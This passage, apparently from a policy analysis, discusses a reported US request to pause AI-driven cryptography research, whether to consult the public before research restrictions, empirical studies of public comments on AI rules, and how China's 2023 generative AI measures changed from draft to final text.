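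These accounts rely largely on unnamed sources. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported on 8 December that the agency disputed the reports of a request to pause. VandeHei was unsure whether every company had complied. Several news organisations described much the same request, so it was probably made in some form, but its exact terms are uncertain.

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards, which are designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. They had restricted access to the findings and were not publishing their methods. They neither announced nor denied a pause.

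The companies defended the research, arguing that testing a model's skill at cryptography shows what it can do before release, and that finding a weakness in a cryptographic system early gives defenders time to replace it. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Academics who use the companies' services to study such attacks may therefore get more refusals, even if the government never regulates their work.

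### Careful disclosure without slower research

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, accepted that researchers should be careful about disclosing weaknesses in systems people use. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) opposed slowing the discoveries themselves. She argued that people trust modern cryptography because researchers have spent decades attacking it in the open, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, but her argument does not depend on it.

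The joint statement supports her second point. If two companies found weaknesses separately, a third laboratory might too, and it might not tell anyone. A pause could still be useful if American companies were well ahead. Both companies expect to move their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, so slowing an attacker by even six months would protect a good deal of data.

The case for a pause is weaker if the pause covers all cryptography research. Governments and companies are hurrying to adopt new standards, so this is a particularly bad time to stop looking for faults in them. On 30 November Anthropic published results about some of the mathematics used in newer encryption. Goldwasser noted that the proposed attack would need quantum computing far beyond anything available, and she welcomed the findings as a way of testing the foundations. A rule that restricted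 working attacks on deployed systems, but not research like this, would fit her distinction between disclosure and discovery.

According to Reuters, the NSA was considering much broader and more lasting restrictions. It might require security clearances for sensitive work and limit what commercial AI users can find (The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*). It might also claim a first look at significant findings. US clearances generally go only to citizens, so requiring them could exclude many people in a university laboratory. If the first look meant letting the NSA approve papers, a university might lose the fundamental research exclusion from export controls and then have to check whether its foreign students could lawfully take part.

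Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The New Crypto Wars*, opposes a government monopoly on such discoveries because of the NSA's record. In 2007 two researchers publicly explained how someone with secret information could predict the output of Dual_EC_DRBG, a standard method of generating random numbers. Leaked documents later described NSA efforts to influence commercial cryptography so that the agency could exploit it, and the US standards institute withdrew its support for the method in 2014. Hinchcliffe adds that the newly found weaknesses have not been shown to be deliberate. The history is still a good reason not to make the NSA the only outside judge of what cryptographers may publish, since the agency breaks codes as well as protecting them.

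### Whether to consult the public

No public consultation preceded the reported request. The government and the companies discussed what to disclose and when, but academic cryptographers had no formal way to take part.

The government had good reasons not to consult the public first. A notice proposing to pause research on a particular kind of encryption would have shown attackers where to look, and the standard comment period would have given them at least a month's head start. The government could also go directly to the companies that had the findings. The law requires no comment period for a voluntary request, and even a binding rule might have qualified for the exceptions for urgent matters or military and foreign affairs.

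These reasons apply much better to the first few weeks than to permanent rules. Officials can ask who should need a clearance, or how long the NSA may hold a paper, without naming any weak algorithms. Public comments might reveal that "sensitive cryptography work" covers an ordinary doctoral thesis, or that a limit on commercial AI services would stop a bank from testing its own security. According to Faisal, the NSA has already shared its proposals with AI companies, so the remaining question is whether academics who would be affected can see them too.

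Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to challenge. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark, 2025) examines how restrictions on AI research could lead to lawsuits under the First Amendment, administrative law and the Fourteenth Amendment. If the government makes a request privately, a court may have no order to review. A company can negotiate over the request, but an academic who loses access to a model or a collaborator because of it may never learn why.

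A reasonable compromise would allow a short emergency pause without consultation, with a fixed end date, and require public comment before any longer restriction. During the pause, a small group of academic cryptographers with security clearances could advise on the secret findings. They could not speak for the whole field, but they might notice if the pause was stopping work that defenders needed.

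## Who comments, what evidence they bring and whether rules change

People who argue for taking comments before any lasting restriction on cryptography research assume that academics would send in something useful and that officials might act on it. Researchers have tested both assumptions across many consultations. Universities supply more published evidence than companies, but there is much less reason to think that this evidence determines what goes into a rule.

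### What commenters on US AI policy cite

Tran and colleagues searched the Federal Register for eight terms, such as "large language model" and "open model weights", which returned 208 results. They kept 40 dockets from 10 agencies. Each docket was strongly related to AI and had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. This selection leaves out consultations that led to no response, so the results can't show how often agencies ask for evidence and then take no action.

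The search found 13,698 comments. Tran and colleagues removed 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, because earlier research suggested that such comments rarely have much substance. Individuals wrote 8,327 of the removed comments, and most of the rest were form letters. Tran and colleagues also removed mass campaigns, unreadable files and extra attachments, which left 2,664 comments, about a fifth of the total.

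The results therefore describe long submissions, mostly from organisations. They would leave out a one-page comment from a doctoral student pointing out that a definition of "developer" covers fine-tuning, even though it might be one of the more useful comments an agency received.

Tran and colleagues used a language model to extract the citations and tested it against comments they had annotated by hand. Of the 26,540 sources they classified, just over half were websites and a fifth were research articles. Longer comments cite more, so they compared commenters at equal length:

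| Commenter | Citations relative to a business | Expected citations in a comment of typical length |
|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 | 9.6 |
| Civil society group | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Trade group or coalition | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Business | 1 | 4.0 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 2.5 |

Each figure in the last column is the ratio multiplied by 4.01, the number the statistical model predicts for a business. The differences among the top four groups are too small to be statistically reliable.

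Universities stand out most for citing research articles, which they did about eight times as often as businesses. The uncertainty is large (the 95 per cent interval runs from 4.6 to 14.6 times), but even the lowest figure is a big difference. Trade groups cited research about as often as businesses did, but they cited government documents more than twice as often and legal sources more than three times as often. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies rely on informal sources while their associations make the legal case. If so, looking at companies alone understates the evidence that industry as a whole gives officials.

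Preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, made up 41.9 per cent of the citations to research, and this share did not differ reliably between types of commenter. Of the 921 different preprints cited, 43.5 per cent later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue, and some of the recent ones may still do so. Preprints are free to read and come out quickly. Regulators themselves have a stake in open research, because a rule that delayed the publication of AI research would also delay evidence that people now bring to consultations.

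Just over half of the 779 commenters in the self-citation analysis cited their own organisation's work at least once, but 38 of them made 54.8 per cent of all self-citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade groups or coalitions. Tran and colleagues found no reliable difference in self-citation between types of commenter, although they had expected businesses to cite themselves more than others because an earlier study of public health consultations had found that industry did.

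Tran and colleagues write in their discussion that businesses "most often refer to their own research", but their figures contradict this. In a follow-up analysis, 40.3 per cent of the works that universities cited were their own, against 15.6 per cent for businesses. A larger share of businesses' self-citations were preprints, which have not been peer reviewed (64.1 per cent, compared with 38.5 per cent for universities). The preprint result rests on only 117 business self-citations, and Tran and colleagues treat it as a lead for further study.

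A laboratory may cite its own papers simply because it did the relevant experiment. But if ten comments all cite the same group's papers, an official has less independent evidence than the number of citations suggests.

### What citation counts miss

Tran and colleagues could not test whether any of this evidence influenced officials, because many of the dockets have not led to a regulation. They also did not examine how commenters used their sources, so a paper counts the same whether a commenter relies on it or attacks it.

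Some of the most valuable evidence in comments has no citation. OpenAI told NTIA that it had caught state-linked hackers using ChatGPT, which few outsiders could have seen, and NTIA repeated the account in its report. In a survey that Tran and colleagues cite, 115 former staff of the US Environmental Protection Agency said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. University researchers can provide both, and so can a company with private records of how people use its product.

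This weakens one of the study's main conclusions. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone, partly because companies cite so little. But people worry that companies have an advantage because they know things about their own systems that nobody else can check, and counting references to public sources is a poor way to detect that advantage. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that companies have other routes to influence, including lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress.

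Tran and colleagues also describe civil society groups as "honest brokers", who widen officials' choices, and businesses as "issue advocates", who narrow them. The evidence for these labels is thin because, as Tran and colleagues admit, the data do not record which policies a comment supports. A campaign group could cite 40 sources of four different kinds and use them all to argue for the same policy.

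### Consultations in three countries

Aaronson and Moreno compared NTIA's request for comment on open model weights with consultations in Australia and Colombia. They counted 510 submissions in Australia (about one per 50,000 people), 326 in the United States (about one per million) and 73 in Colombia (about one per 700,000). Australia may have had the highest rate partly because, during the comment period, a public inquiry reported on "Robodebt", a scheme that had unlawfully used automated tools to reclaim welfare payments.

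A low number of replies matters if a government wants to know what the public thinks, but a few well-informed replies could settle a technical question, such as whether a rule would cover a university's published model.

The mix of respondents also varied between countries. Individuals sent three-quarters of the American comments but only 36 per cent of the 447 submissions that Australia published. Firms sent 24 per cent of the Australian submissions, and universities, think tanks and research institutes sent 15 per cent. In Colombia, 42 of the 73 respondents came from academia, 18 from the private sector and only 3 from civil society organisations.

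On 27 January 2024, Colombia's science ministry released a draft "roadmap" for the ethical and sustainable adoption of AI. The consultation ran from 29 January to 6 February, but the ministry didn't announce it on social media until 1 February. Its announcements did not include the draft, which one respondent had trouble finding. The final roadmap came out on 12 February.

Officials could have read 73 responses in six days, so the speed alone does not prove that they ignored them. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that its technical staff had analysed the comments and added relevant contributions to the final document. But the final version kept the draft's structure and content and did not mark any changes that came from the consultation. The ministry had already consulted academics and industry leaders while preparing the draft, so their views may have reached it earlier. Academics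 were the largest group of respondents, but they had no way to find out whether their responses had made any difference.

Aaronson and Moreno concluded that none of the three governments was responsive, but this does not fit well with their own account of Australia. They describe how the Australian government, in its interim response, matched public concerns with measures and replied to points from the software company Salesforce, the Insurance Council of Australia and an anonymous individual, among others. Some submissions had called for specialist oversight, and the government set up a temporary expert group to help design safeguards and promised to consider a permanent one.

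Australia was responsive if that means telling people what officials heard and what they will do about it. Aaronson and Moreno seem to apply a stricter test, since they say that none of the governments took the comments and changed policy. That claim is easier to defend, because the expert group's term ended in September 2024 and the government later dropped the mandatory guardrails. But the Australian consultation began with a discussion paper rather than a draft rule, so there was not yet a policy to change. Aaronson and Moreno also give Australia the same marks as Colombia in their summary table, although they found no documentation of how Colombia had used the comments. A better scale would rate whether a government replied to commenters separately from whether it agreed with them.

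### Whether comments change US rules

Political scientists have studied the same distinction in US rulemaking for decades. In a 2026 study of 854 federal rules issued from 2017 to 2023, Alexander Love compared the comments that agencies cited with changes in the binding text. Tran and colleagues report that about two-thirds of the citations came with no change to the rule. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups.

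According to Love, agencies acknowledge comments to build a record they can defend in court, while keeping their freedom to decide. US law encourages this. Courts long treated the duty to respond as part of deciding whether a rule was arbitrary, and about a decade ago the Supreme Court began to describe it as a procedural requirement of the Administrative Procedure Act (Levin, 2025). An agency that expects a trade association to sue therefore has good reason to discuss the association's comment at length, even if it disagrees with all of it. Similarly, a university group named in the preamble of a rule may not have changed anything in the rule.

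The remaining third does not measure influence either, because an agency may cite a comment to support a change it had already decided to make.

Some early studies of whose comments succeed found little sign that businesses had disproportionate influence. In 2006, Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee found that business comments influenced the content of final rules and that other comments did not, and later work with more data has mostly supported this finding. One reason may be that others often do not take part. Rossi and Stack (2023) note that many rulemakings receive no comments from individual citizens or public interest groups.

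*Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research in which individuals tended to send mass comments with little new information, while organised interests sent enormous comments that seemed designed for later lawsuits. In a study of financial rules, however, most comments simply provided information, and few threatened to involve the courts or Congress. Large campaigns do not seem to make up for a lack of detail. Tran and colleagues excluded mass comments from their data, citing earlier research that found they had little measurable influence on final rules.

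The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* is more encouraging for researchers with a narrow request. Agencies made changes on 42 per cent of the issues that commenters raised about rules with a large economic impact. They did so more than half the time when commenters only wanted clearer wording, but significantly less often when commenters wanted a change of substance. Agencies replied at length to comments about a rule's legal basis but rarely changed the policy as a result.

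Clarifications and substantive changes are harder to separate than these figures suggest. If a rule applies to anyone who "develops" a model, asking whether that includes fine-tuning is a request for clearer wording, but the answer could decide whether hundreds of laboratories have to comply. Academics may have more influence by asking questions like this than by defending open science in general.

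### Changes that nobody asked for

In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) studied rule changes in more detail than earlier researchers by following individual obligations, such as a deadline or a reporting duty, from draft to final rule. They examined EPA rulemakings from 2010 to 2022, using a language model to match each comment to the obligations it discussed. Their main comparison covers 12,243 proposed obligations in 29 rulemakings.

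The EPA revised 69.0 per cent of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed, and 51.5 per cent of the others. Comments may not explain this difference of 17.5 percentage points. When Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rulemaking, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. Some rulemakings may both attract many comments and change a lot, perhaps because the first draft was weak or the subject was controversial.

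The EPA was also no more likely to revise obligations that drew opposition than those that drew support. It revised 62.3 per cent of obligations with at least one opponent and 68.3 per cent of those with at least one supporter, a difference that is not statistically clear.

Most of the revisions changed obligations that no commenter had addressed. Fan and Yao take this as evidence that comments are not the main cause of changes. The evidence is good but not conclusive, because a comment that attacks a rule's whole approach could lead officials to rewrite obligations the comment never mentions. Their sample also over-represents environmental rules that received a lot of attention, so the percentages may not apply to AI rules.

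They place the inequality earlier, in who has the resources to find the clause that matters and explain what is wrong with it. Slater described a similar "capacity gap" among open-source developers in California.

Their figures are also a reason for caution about before-and-after comparisons. If an agency revises half of its less-discussed obligations anyway, a change that matches someone's comment is weak evidence that the comment caused it.

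### China's 2023 measures on generative AI

Neither NTIA nor the White House published a draft policy for comment, so researchers cannot compare a draft with a final version. They can do so for China's rules on generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images and other content. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a draft on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. It issued the final measures with six other agencies on 10 July, and they took effect on 15 August.

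China's draft rules on generative AI are ambiguous about whether they cover purely internal research. DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) translates the draft as applying to the "research, development, and use" of generative AI products and to services for the public, so a university could be covered even if nobody outside it ever used its model. Kawashima (川島, 2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, also reads the draft as covering everything from development to the provision of services. But the Chinese sentence can also mean that the rules apply to people who develop or use such products to serve the public, which would leave out purely internal research.

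The final text removed the ambiguity. In the translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), the rules do not apply to companies, education and research institutions and various other bodies that research, develop and use the technology but have not offered generative AI services to the public in mainland China. Other provisions became easier as well:

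| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Research with no public service | Possibly covered | Exempt |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that it is true and accurate | Providers must take effective steps to make it more so |
| Security assessment | Before any service to the public | For services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people |
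| Prohibited output | Prevent a repeat within three months, for example by retraining | Stop it, remove it, correct the model and report it |
| Fines set by the measures themselves | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in serious cases | None |

The exemption probably changed less for universities than the table implies. Even in the draft, most of the specific duties fell on "providers", who use generative AI to offer services such as chat or image generation. A laboratory that trained a model and used it only internally would have had few of these duties with or without the exemption.

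The change in wording mattered more for models shared with a limited group. The draft did not define "the public", and Sun and Zeng had earlier asked in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* whether the term included a private organisation that licensed a service for internal use. The final wording partly answers their question. If a university in Beijing lets another university use its model for experiments, the first university now has a good argument that it is serving a research partner and not the public.

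The exemption ends when a laboratory puts a chatbot online for anyone to use. The laboratory would then have to sign agreements with registered users, handle complaints and explain its training data to inspectors. The measures do not specify whether the exemption still applies if the laboratory only posts the model's weights. Publishing weights is not obviously a service, but other people could use them to build one. The EU's exemption for work before release leaves academics with a similar problem.

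### Why the Chinese text changed

Sun and Zeng write that several of the changes "appear attributable" to feedback from industry and legal experts. They name companies including Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime, and research institutes linked to government ministries. Duan, Cai and Jin of the law firm Han Kun also say that the final measures incorporated public comments and do not cover research that provides no service to the public.

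This is plausible, but if comments did produce the exemption, corporate comments are at least as likely to have mattered as academic ones. The clause also lets companies develop generative AI and use it internally without following the measures.

The Cyberspace Administration of China approved its *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023) at an internal meeting on 23 May, 13 days after comments closed, according to the official text. Officials could have read the main submissions and revised the draft in that time, but they could also have started revising it earlier for other reasons, so the timing does not show whether the comments led to the changes.

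One such reason came from the top of the Communist Party. The official Q&A on the measures, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, lists carrying out instructions from Xi Jinping and the party leadership as the first reason for issuing them. On 28 April, in the middle of the comment period, Xi had told a Politburo meeting to pay attention to developing general AI, to create an environment for innovation and to guard against risks. The instruction could explain a general shift towards innovation, though it does not mention research that stays inside an institution.

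The other agencies are another possible source. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, shows that the internet regulator also drafted two earlier sets of AI rules alone and then issued them with other agencies. Of the three sets, the ministries of education and of science and technology signed only the latest. Both had an obvious interest in protecting laboratories and could press their case privately, regardless of the public comments.

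Economic conditions may also have mattered. Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) identifies confidence in the country's technology and broader economic growth as the main influences on Chinese AI policy. A government worried about either might have relaxed the draft even if no one had commented on it.

These explanations are compatible. Officials may have learned from the comments which clause was causing trouble and taken the Politburo's instruction as permission to fix it. To separate the causes, researchers would need the comments and the versions written between April and July. If the exemption first appeared before most comments arrived, for example, the consultation could not have been the main reason for it.

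Sheehan's history also suggests that Chinese academics can be heard outside formal comment periods. Sociologists had studied how algorithms put pressure on food delivery workers, and a magazine article that drew on their research caused a public outcry in 2020. Within about a year, regulators had added protections for such workers to their rules on recommendation algorithms. Companies also persuaded officials to use the term "deep synthesis" instead of the more alarming "deepfakes". In both cases, people influenced how officials saw the problem before there was a draft to comment on.

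None of these studies measures whether a rule led to more or less research. China's measures evidently did not stop companies from publishing model weights, since by 2026 the best-known open models were Chinese, but that does not show that the research exemption helped. Interest in generative AI was growing almost everywhere in 2023, so a simple count of Chinese papers or models before and after August would not separate the exemption's effect from that growth. A better study would compare the change in China with the change in countries that had no such rule. It would also have to account for US controls on advanced chips, which were limiting what Chinese laboratories could train in the same years.
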